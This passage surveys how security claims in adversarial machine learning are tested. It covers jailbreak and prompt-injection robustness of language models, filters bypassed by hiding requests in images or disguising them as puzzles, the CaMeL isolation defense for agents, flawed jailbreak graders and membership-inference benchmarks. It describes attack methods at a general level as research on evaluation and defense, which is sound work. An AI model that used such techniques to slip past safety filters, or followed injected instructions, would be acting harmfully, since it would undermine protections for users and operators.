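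Open-weight models are harder still to protect, because anyone can download the weights and retrain them. Several teams have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Qi and others that broke many recent defenses by changing both the prompt and the weights. It also cites several studies in which models trained to unlearn information stopped producing it, though their weights still contained it.

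Testing these safeguards is difficult too. According to Rando and colleagues, an attacker who changes weights often searches a space with about a thousand times as many dimensions as the input. The tester also has to choose more settings, and a poor choice can make a weak safeguard look strong.

### Refusals credited to the wrong component

Even with a strong attack, a tester can overrate a defense by crediting it with the model's own refusals. Suppose a language model with a filter in front of it refuses 62 of 100 harmful requests. The filter's designers might credit the filter with all 62 refusals, although many may have come from the model.

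Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two. When the filter they studied blocks a request, the user gets a fixed message and the model never sees the request, so a tester can count the filter's refusals exactly. In one test the filter blocked 28 requests and the model refused another 34, so the filter's share was

$$\frac{28}{28 + 34} \approx 45\%$$

The share depended on what the filter could read. It was 0% when the attacker put the request in an image, because the filter read only text and blocked nothing. It was 41% to 45% when the attacker disguised the request as a programming or logic problem, and 99% when the tester showed the filter the plain request behind the disguise, which a filter in a real product would not have. A normal results table would describe all three tests in the same way.

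Researchers can easily make the mistake of testing a defense on the undisguised request instead of what the attacker sent, which gives the defense an advantage. The reference code for one defense, ECSO, has a single field for the prompt, so researchers who copy it faithfully make this mistake without noticing. When Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested ECSO on what the attacker had sent, its largest measured benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3, and the remaining benefit could be due to chance.

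A stronger attack might reduce the number of refusals, but it would not reveal this kind of error, because the tester still wouldn't know which component produced the remaining refusals. The filter's share of refusals also doesn't show how much harm it prevents, since the model might have refused the 28 blocked requests anyway. To measure that, a tester has to attack the same model without the filter. When requests were hidden in images, attacks on a model called Pixtral succeeded 60% of the time with no filter, 59% and 61% with two text-only filters, and 2% with a filter that could read images.

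### Whether the field is making progress

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial research on language models is making less progress than research on images did, because its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Unlike an attack on an image classifier, a jailbreak has no exact test of success, because "harmful" has no formal definition. The attacker may also write anything. Without a precise goal, researchers struggle to optimize attacks with gradients and cannot prove that a defense works, so designers train on known attacks or add filters. Companies also change their models without notice, which can make results impossible to repeat. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on narrower, well-defined problems, even if real attackers would ignore the limits.

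Rando and colleagues gave their 2025 version a milder title, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. It fits the argument better, because researchers who can't measure security reliably can't show that it has stopped improving either. The argument applies less to prompt injection than to jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an injection often has a clear goal, such as making an agent send an email, and a tester can check whether the agent sent it.

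They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but say that security against the worst case has barely improved. OpenAI researchers are more optimistic. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an automated attacker at large scale and report that they used it to make GPT-5.6 "highly robust" to prompt injection. That is the developer's own assessment, and a model trained against one attacker may still be vulnerable to a different one.

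Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared models more directly. Sixteen AI agents in eight teams shared notes while looking for injections, with up to 320 attempts at each of 100 tasks. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted on 1% of tasks, 3.7 Flash on 6%, 3.8 Flash on 10% and Gemini 4 Argon itself on 66%. Three recent open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted on 1%.

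This is progress on a hard test, though the tests did not include OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The injections asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, which a model might take even if it would refuse to steal a password. The Gemini models also ran without the extra defenses Google adds in its products.

Measured security again depended on the attacker. When the three Flash models attacked, Gemini 4 Argon resisted on every task for 150 attempts. Against a copy of itself, it resisted on 87% of tasks, and by 320 attempts the attackers had succeeded on about a third.

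## Defenses that have lasted and what they guarantee

Some defenses have held up for years against people trying to break them. Their designers claimed protection only against a precisely defined kind of attack, used a mechanism that takes a few sentences to explain, and accepted a drawback that others could measure. The best known are adversarial training and randomized smoothing, which protect image classifiers, and differential privacy, which protects training data. Isolation, a newer approach for AI agents, follows similar principles, but outsiders have tested it much less.

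### Adversarial training

Adversarially trained classifiers usually lost only a few points in re-tests that destroyed other defenses. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal of this training as a contest between an attacker and a developer:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

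Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\delta$ for the change to an image. The attacker picks the permitted change that raises the loss $L$ the most. The developer picks the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over all images and their labels.

To approximate this, the developer attacks the model during training. In each round, the developer runs a gradient attack on a batch of images using the current weights, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the attacked images correctly. The next round needs new attacks because the weights have changed. If the developer reused a stored set, the model could learn to handle those particular images while others just as close to the originals still fooled it. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as long.

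The one-pixel classifier described earlier shows how adversarial training differs from gradient masking. Rounding hid the gradient but left the boundary between "dark" and "light" at 0.55, whereas adversarial training is meant to move the boundary. The attacker can raise the dark pixel from 0.52 to 0.57, so the boundary has to be above 0.57 to protect it. But if another pixel is correctly labeled "light" at 0.60, the attacker can lower it to 0.55, so the boundary can't be above 0.55, and no boundary protects both pixels. Conflicts like this may be one reason why robust models make more mistakes on ordinary images.

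If training found the worst permitted change to every image and the loss stayed low, the model would be secure against all permitted changes. Adversarial training searches for that change with a gradient attack, which can miss it, so the training doesn't prove that the model is secure. Mądry and colleagues offered evidence that the attack comes close to the worst change. They ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it ended at nearly the same loss each time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, published their code and invited other researchers to attack their models.

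The attacks in the 2018 re-test of ICLR defenses mostly worked by recovering gradients that the defenses had hidden. That didn't help against adversarial training, which leaves the gradients usable and trains the model against attacks that use them. However, the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites later work showing that this protection holds mainly against the types of attack used in training.

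The method has improved a lot since then. In April 2026, RobustBench, the public leaderboard for image defenses, listed these results for CIFAR-10 against an attacker who may change each color value by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Current leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |
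| A certified defense | 44.73% | 32.64% |

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson and colleagues, describes the leading CIFAR-10 model, which was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images and still misclassifies about one image in four under attack. Harder tasks are much further from being solved. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of 10, the leading model on RobustBench classifies 75.22% of ordinary images correctly and 42.66% under attack.

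The second-placed CIFAR-10 entry adds a component called MeanSparse to the leading model. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard test, was 75.28%, higher than the leading model's. An attack that approximated MeanSparse's gradient then reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the leading model's accuracy.

The leader's ordinary accuracy is only about one point below that of the undefended model in the table, but that model is far from the best available. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers reach 99.5%, so the leader makes more than twelve times as many mistakes as they do on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* also compares 184 robust models with undefended models of the same or a similar design. For robustness under the usual pixel limits, the average loss of ordinary accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet (a collection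 of larger photographs), and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however much developers scale up this kind of training. They estimate that people would reach about the same limit, because changes of this size can produce images that no longer match their original labels.

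### Randomized smoothing

A figure such as 73.71% is only an upper bound on a model's accuracy under attack, but a certified defense also has a proven lower bound. The certified model in the table is guaranteed at least 32.24%, and the best known attack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so the true figure lies in the narrow range between them. But the model classifies fewer than half of ordinary images correctly, and Zhang notes that certified methods with meaningful guarantees for small models often don't scale to larger ones.

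Randomized smoothing works with a network of any size. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than a radius $R$ can alter that answer:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

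The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The winning answer comes up for a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and the runner-up for a share $p_B$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the vote splits 90 to 10, then

$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$$

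The proof works because a small change to the image moves its cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In this example, a change of size 0.3 can cut the winner's share from 90% to 75% at worst, and the share can't fall to 50% until the change reaches 0.64. This is true whatever the network does, so an attacker gains nothing by knowing its weights. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

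The guarantee excludes some changes that nobody would see. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each color value, with values scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 levels out of 255 to one value, or about 5 levels to each of 1,000 values. Raising all 150,528 color values in a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph by one level would be invisible, but it is a change of size 1.52, far outside the radius. The guarantee also doesn't cover a rotated image or a large sticker.

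The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If the network labels 90% of the noisy copies of a cat "dog", the certificate guarantees that the answer stays "dog" within the radius. The shares are also estimates. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same answer, a tester who wants 99.9% confidence can rely on a share of only about 87%, which lowers the radius to roughly 0.56. Testing 1,000 copies means running the network 1,000 times for each answer.

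Noise also makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ got 67% of ordinary images right and had a certified correct answer for 49% at a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, it got 44% right and had a certified correct answer for 12% at a radius of 3.

### Differential privacy

The first robustness proof for smoothing borrowed its mathematics from differential privacy, a guarantee for people whose data a system uses. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ only in one person's data. A randomized procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

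$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

In this formula, $\varepsilon$ is a privacy parameter, unrelated to the pixel limit. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the output is almost equally likely whether or not the data include any particular person.

For example, a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have used an illegal drug. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user therefore says "yes" 75% of the time and anyone else 25%. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1.

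Suppose a snoop thinks there is a 10% chance that a neighbor has used the drug, and then sees the neighbor's "yes". The odds triple from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance. The snoop can't learn more from that answer with faster computers, better algorithms or other facts about the neighbor, because the coin flips removed the rest of the information. Image defenses usually failed because inputs that fooled the model still existed, and the defenses depended on attackers not finding them.

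The random answers make the survey less precise. If 10% of the 1,000 people have used the drug, about 30% will say "yes", and the researcher can estimate the true share by doubling this and subtracting 50 percentage points. But the margin of error is about three times as large as with truthful answers, so the survey needs more than nine times as many people to be equally precise.

Differentially private training limits how much any one record can influence each adjustment of the weights, then adds noise. This usually makes the model less accurate, especially on rare cases, where few records support the right answer. The loss of accuracy can still compare well with that of other defenses, as it did in the 2024 re-test of privacy defenses by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr.

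A guarantee can also hold but be too weak to matter. Suppose an attacker guesses whose records a model trained on and wrongly names 0.1% of non-members. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker can correctly name at most 0.27% of members. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is about 298%, which rules out nothing. Repeated use weakens the guarantee too. If the researcher asks the same question ten times and people toss new coins each time, the ratio can reach $3^{10}$, or 59,049. Training uses the data each time it adjusts the weights, which happens thousands of times, so developers have to track the total privacy loss. They also have to decide what counts as one person's data. If the guarantee protects single records and a patient has five, that patient's $\varepsilon$ is five times as large.

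Bugs can remove the protection altogether. If a survey app generates its coin tosses from the clock, anyone who knows when a person answered can reconstruct the tosses and may learn the person's true answer. In training, a programmer might limit the average influence of a batch of records instead of the influence of each one, which would leave an unusual record exposed. Testers can detect some of these mistakes because the guarantee sets a numerical limit on how well an attack can do. If an attack correctly names 1% of members where the proof allows at most 0.27%, and chance can't explain the difference, the code or the proof must be wrong.

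### Isolation for AI agents

Databases once had a weakness much like prompt injection. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and programs ran them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* recounts that programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious text. Ordinary language has no comparable structure, so isolation defenses impose one from outside the model.

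The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces the idea to an earlier, informal proposal called the Dual LLM pattern. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file:

1. A privileged model, which sees the request but not the file, writes a short program to read the file, find the amount and the account, and send the money.
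2. A quarantined model reads the file and picks out the amount and the account. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tracks where each value came from and checks a set of rules before each action.

If the bill contains a hidden instruction to email the user's passwords to a stranger, the agent can't carry it out, because the program has no step for sending email. An attacker who can edit the bill can still change the account number. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such a payment, but people who see many requests may start approving them without reading.

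CaMeL also doesn't try to stop planted text from making a summary misleading. If a user pastes an attacker's text into the request, the system will trust it. Information can also leak indirectly, for example through whether a program stops with an error. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* reports that, in CaMeL's original results, agents completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with the defense and 84% without it, and that the defense nearly tripled the amount of text processed. Later tests found much greater drawbacks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise injections over six rounds. The model was given only each injection's success rate and was not told which defense was in use.

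| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

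The original test used o3, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI. The privileged model has to write a correct program without seeing the data, and the smaller models here are probably worse at that. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL prevented very few attacks and lowered task success by 30 points. A stronger attacker would probably have succeeded against the undefended model more often, which would make CaMeL look more worthwhile.

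CaMeL does worst when the agent has to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in which the agent must respond to what it finds, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main test, which completed 10% to 60% without a defense. No attack succeeded either, but an agent that did nothing would get the same scores. Three of the six authors also helped to design DRIFT, a rival defense that completed 12% to 37%. Even so, their explanation that CaMeL cannot replan is convincing, because CaMeL writes its program before it reads any untrusted text. AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark, did little to test for this problem because only 6 of its 97 tasks require this kind of replanning.

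A 2026 successor called ROPE blocks a sensitive action unless its details, such as the payee, trace back to the user. GPT-4o-mini completed 43% of the AgentDyn tasks with ROPE and 47% without a defense, while attack success fell from 59% to 3% with ROPE. These results come from Ma and colleagues, four of whom also designed ROPE, so outsiders still need to test it.

CaMeL doesn't yet count as a lasting defense. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* reported in June 2026 that nobody had run a standard independent test of such systems against attackers who know how they work. The main argument for CaMeL rests on its design and holds however an attacker words an injection, as long as the interpreter has no bugs and someone has written the right rules.

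### Do they last only because they promise little?

A defense can resist every attack and still be useless. A classifier that labels every image "cat" can't be fooled by changing the image, but it would be right for only one in ten images on CIFAR-10. CaMeL's scores on AgentDyn look similar, with strong resistance to attacks but few tasks completed.

A narrow claim alone doesn't make a defense last. RobustBench lists five defended CIFAR-10 models whose accuracy under attack is below 8%, four of them below 2%, even though they were tested under the same limit on pixel changes as the top-ranked model. Adversarial training lasted because it changed how the model classifies images, and the protection first reported for it was close to what was measured under later attacks.

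Other people can also build on a true claim. The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44% to 74% under the same pixel limit. For randomized smoothing, the first proof guaranteed a small radius. A second team proved a larger one for the same voting method, and Cohen and colleagues then proved the largest possible. Each new proof applied to existing classifiers.

However, this progress is still limited to the kinds of attack the defenses originally covered. Thirty more points of accuracy against small pixel changes don't help against an attacker who uses a sticker. The usefulness of such a narrow guarantee depends on the task. A company whose agent pays salaries from a fixed list could use CaMeL and lose little functionality, but one whose agent has to follow instructions it finds on unfamiliar websites could hardly use it at all.

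## Errors and favorable conditions in attack papers

Attack papers contain errors too, and many of them make systems look less secure than they are. One working example is enough to refute a claim of security, so a reviewer may accept an attack without asking how often it works, what the attacker gains or how much it depends on a convenient setup. These errors are best documented for jailbreaks and for membership inference on language models.

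### Graders that count useless answers

Since jailbreaks have no exact test of success, researchers have to judge answers that may be partial, wrong or nonsense. Some avoid this judgment by searching each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counting any answer without one as a success.

Yong and colleagues reported that translating harmful questions into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. Their paper included the start of a response that looked like bomb instructions. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this for *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, the full answers were mostly vague or incoherent and contained nothing usable about explosives.

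They then had five people score 1,361 answers to jailbreak prompts, from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully jailbroken, and compared the scores with those of automated graders.

| Grader | Average score compared with people |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.48 too high |
| Language model asked whether the answer was a refusal | 0.35 too high |
| Language model asked how harmful the answer was | 0.21 too high |
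| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0.16 too low |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 0.01 too high |
| StrongREJECT, their own grader | 0.01 too high |

The search for refusal phrases also tended to rank attacks in the wrong order. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so a researcher who relied on it would tend to pick a poor attack.

StrongREJECT uses a language model to judge whether an answer is a refusal and to rate how specific and convincing it is. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer gets the average of the two ratings.

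In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of grader matters. They ran eight jailbreaks against three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and graded the results in three ways.

| Attack | Search for refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
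| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first under two of the three graders and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of one model's translation answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Nobody has checked the Qwen3 grader against human labels for these answers, so 2.7% may not be the true rate either.

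For *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 kinds of jailbreak on GPT-4o mini, threw out the obvious refusals and collected human labels for 330 of the remaining answers. Only about 73, or 22%, were complete answers to the harmful question. The grader from a benchmark called JailbreakRadar passed about 305 of the 330, which would give a success rate of 92%. StrongREJECT's grader found only about a quarter of the complete answers.

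Huang and colleagues built a grader that first extracts the parts of an answer that address the original question, then judges only those parts. Its judgments matched the labels 97% of the time, but they also chose the definition of success. They used a smaller version to re-score the 11 attacks on 12 models and found that some worked much less often than first reported. These attacks typically rewrite or split up the request, so the model answers a different question. Part of the drop may come from testing on different models.

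### Answers that sound right but are wrong

A model may give a detailed, relevant answer that is wrong. Researchers can't easily check this for bomb instructions, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them, and measured how much accuracy the models lost:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

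Llama 3.1 70B normally answered 93.9% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly. Under an attack called PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, its accuracy fell to about 8%, a relative drop (or "jailbreak tax") of 91%. Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions that the model answered.

Nikolić and colleagues also reworded mathematics problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of these problems without being specially trained to do so. PAIR and the related attack TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, but the attacks tested on this model lowered its accuracy by up to 26%.

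Attacks that retrained the model or filled the prompt with examples of compliance reduced its accuracy only slightly. An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost, and larger models did not lose less.

Souly and colleagues ranked PAIR among the most effective jailbreaks, which seems to contradict the 91% jailbreak tax. One likely reason for the difference is that their grader rates whether an answer is specific and convincing, and a wrong answer can be both. Small changes to a question also matter more in mathematics than in most requests, because changing one number makes the answer wrong.

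*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders would pass convincing but wrong answers, using 154 answers from models that had chosen to give a false reply instead of refusing. Gemini 3 Flash, following StrongREJECT's instructions, passed 95.5% of them. The paper's own grader, which looks up each step on the web and checks that the steps are in a workable order, still passed 42.2%. Nobody checked all 154 answers for errors, so some may have been correct.

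Wu and colleagues also re-graded multi-step answers that four benchmarks had labeled as successful jailbreaks. Their grader rejected 51% of those from JailbreakBench, 35% from WildGuardMix, 22% from GPTFuzz and none from JailbreakQR. Each sample had only 49 to 77 answers, and a rejection means only that the grader's result differed from the benchmark's label. They also note that a wrong answer still counts as a safety failure when the model should not have engaged at all, for example with a request for threats against a named person.

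### Rebuilding published attacks

A published success rate may also be wrong because the attack doesn't work as described. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Jailbreak Foundry* by having AI agents rebuild 30 jailbreaks from their papers, with help from the original code for 22. Each test used the same target model and requests as the original paper, and the same grader where possible.

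Of the 30 rebuilt attacks, 18 came within five percentage points of the published rate, 7 fell more than five points below it, and 5 were more than five points above it. The table gives examples of each.

| Attack | Published success rate | Rebuilt success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 41.6% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| FlipAttack | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| TAP | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% |
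| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% |
| JailExpert | 76.0% | 90.0% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% |

On average, the rebuilt attacks did 0.26 points better than the originals. However, Fang and colleagues gave an extra round of repairs only to attacks that had fallen more than ten points short of their published rates. Without that round, the average would have been one or two points below the published rates, which is still close.

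The agents often needed the original code. For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues also tried rebuilding them from the paper alone. These rebuilt attacks succeeded 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 86.3% when rebuilt with the code and 77.0% in the original papers. Failing to reproduce an attack from its paper therefore doesn't show that the published result is wrong.

These rebuilds suggest that the original work was honest and competent, but they can't reveal a bad grader. If the original grader counted nonsense as success, a rebuild that uses the same grader will too.

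An accurate success rate can also go out of date. TAP's 94% was against GPT-4o, and the rebuilt version never succeeded against GPT-5.1, a model from 2025. The 30 attacks averaged 74.5% against GPT-4o and 29.5% against GPT-5.1, although one still succeeded 94% of the time against GPT-5.1.

### Privacy tests that only detect dates

Many tests of membership inference on language models didn't measure leakage. To test an attack, a researcher needs some texts that the model trained on, called members, and some that it didn't, called non-members. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers have often treated old Wikipedia articles as members and articles written after the model's training as non-members.

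Suppose a model finished training in 2022 and one of the test texts describes an election in 2023. Anyone can tell without running the model that this text was not in its training data. An attack that responds to dates, or to anything else that changes over time, will appear to have extracted private information.

In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to separate texts in a language model's training data (members) from texts outside it (non-members). The classifier only counted words and never consulted the model. On WikiMIA, a popular test set of Wikipedia excerpts, it picked out the member from a random pair of texts about 99% of the time. The attack introduced with that test set was right 74% of the time against one large model. The most useful words for the classifier included "2014", "2022"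 and "2023".

Such differences are hard to remove. Meeus and some of the same colleagues had earlier built a test set from Project Gutenberg books, matching the original publication years of members and non-members. The word counter still separated the two groups almost perfectly, partly because the website had changed its standard introductory text. The counter still did well after they cut the first and last tenth of each book.

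In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) also worked without using the model, and they beat the best published attack on all eight test sets they examined. The table shows the share of members found in four of these sets. The limit is the largest share of non-members that the method may wrongly name as members.

| Test set | Limit on false alarms | Best published attack | Guessing without the model |
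|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Scientific papers one month apart | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

For WikiMIA, just checking whether every date in a text was before 2023 found 52.3% of members, more than the best attack did. The margin in the last row is tiny, but a method that ignores the model should find only about 1% of members there. Even within one month, vocabulary had changed enough that the later papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase from a conference's submission template.

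A fair test divides the texts at random before training. When Meeus and colleagues used data divided this way, their word counter did little better than chance. So did all the published attacks they tried on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, including five recent ones that supposedly improved on earlier methods.

This doesn't prove that language models keep their training data private. Random groups of web texts often share passages, so the training data may contain much of a non-member's text, which makes members and non-members harder to tell apart. Removing the overlapping texts can make the two groups different again. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) cites later work in which a stronger attack succeeded on models with up to a billion parameters, though its success was limited when a model had been trained on each text only once.

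Newer test sets address the problem. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a copy of a model saved partway through training. Texts the model had already seen count as members, texts scheduled for later count as non-members, and both come from the same source. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) provides matched and deliberately mismatched groups, so researchers can measure how much a mismatch changes an attack's score.

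Meeus and colleagues point out that other researchers have also used these flawed test sets to judge whether unlearning or watermarking protects training data. A defense that changes what a model reveals might seem to have no effect if the attack was only detecting dates.

### Convenient settings

Some attacks look strong mainly because of the setting researchers tested them in. One example is gradient inversion, which reconstructs private data from federated learning updates. According to Zhang, a 2025 survey by Carletti and colleagues found that these attacks are often strongest when the batch size is one, so each update is computed from a single image.

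With a larger batch, the device sends an average:

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i$$

Here $B$ is the batch size and $g_i$ is the gradient for image $i$. When $B$ is 1, the attacker gets that image's gradient directly, but when $B$ is 100, the attacker has to separate 100 gradients from their average. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) adds that a leading attack of the time depended on two strong assumptions that its designers had not stated.

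Newer attacks have overcome much of the batch-size limit on recovering training images from gradients. Early attacks weakened above a batch size of 8, and a later one reached 48, according to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024). *SPEAR* (2024) describes exact recovery of batches of up to about 25 images. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) report that an attacker who only observes an update can recover 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128. Their attack assumes that each device sends the gradient from a single training step.

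A company that dismissed the early attacks as unrealistic and relied on large batches for privacy would have been mistaken. An attack that works under easy conditions can be an early sign of a real weakness, even if it is a poor measure of current risk.

Zhang also cites a 2024 survey by Suya and colleagues of black-box attacks on classifiers. It found recurring faults in how researchers test, including cherry-picked threat models and tests that are not adaptive or leave out strong attackers. A cherry-picked threat model can make an attack look like an advance when it does better only under assumptions chosen to suit it. For instance, an attack that needs a classifier's exact scores might beat other attacks in the laboratory but be useless against a product that returns only a label.

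### How repeated tries change the figure

Counted by request instead of by try, a low success rate can become a high one. If a jailbreak has a 2% chance of working on each independent try, its chance of working at least once in 100 tries is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

If the attack instead always works on 2 requests in 100 and never on the others, it also succeeds on 2% of tries, but trying each request 100 times still works for only 2% of requests.

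Repeated tries also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If an attack never works but the grader wrongly marks 1% of answers as successes, the grader has about a 63% chance of recording at least one success in 100 tries.

Nguyen and colleagues' results show how both repeated tries and the choice of grader affect the measured success rate. They sent Llama 2 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, with no jailbreak. After one try per request, no grader counted any successes. After 100 tries, the success rate was 100% according to a search for refusal phrases and 50% according to the Qwen3 grader. One of the researchers read the answers and put the rate at roughly 42%, though without formal criteria.

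None of the eight jailbreaks succeeded on more than 30% of requests against the same model, as graded by Qwen3. Repeating the unaltered request therefore worked better than any of them, although the jailbreaks had at most 25 tries per request. A paper that tries its jailbreak many times but the unaltered request only once will credit the jailbreak with successes that come from repetition.

The number of tries can change which attack looks better. On another model, Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat the science-fiction story attack by 64% to 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues let the story attack collect five answers instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, the story attack won by 66% to 16%.

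### When an occasional success is enough

Attack researchers can reply that even an attack that rarely works refutes a claim of security. This is right if the attacker stayed within the stated threat model, the success was real, and the claim was that no attack of that kind could succeed. If a developer says that a model never helps with a certain task, one correct, complete response disproves the claim, even if it took 100 tries to get.

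The reply also matters in practice when an attacker can easily make many attempts and recognize a success. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks against GPT-4o and found that only two averaged above 0.5 out of 1, but when they took the best result for each request, the average was 0.95. An attacker who wants an agent to forward a private email can keep sending prompt injections until the email arrives. But if the goal is a recipe for a poison, the attacker may get 100 answers, two of them correct, and have no safe way to tell which two.

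An occasional successful attack is weak evidence against a claim that a defense reduces how often attacks succeed, because the defense may have stopped most of them. Similarly, one correct guess about whether a record was in the training data doesn't show that a model leaks data, since a coin toss would be right half the time. To show a leak, the attacker has to guess more accurately than someone who never used the model.

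## Attacks seen against deployed detection systems

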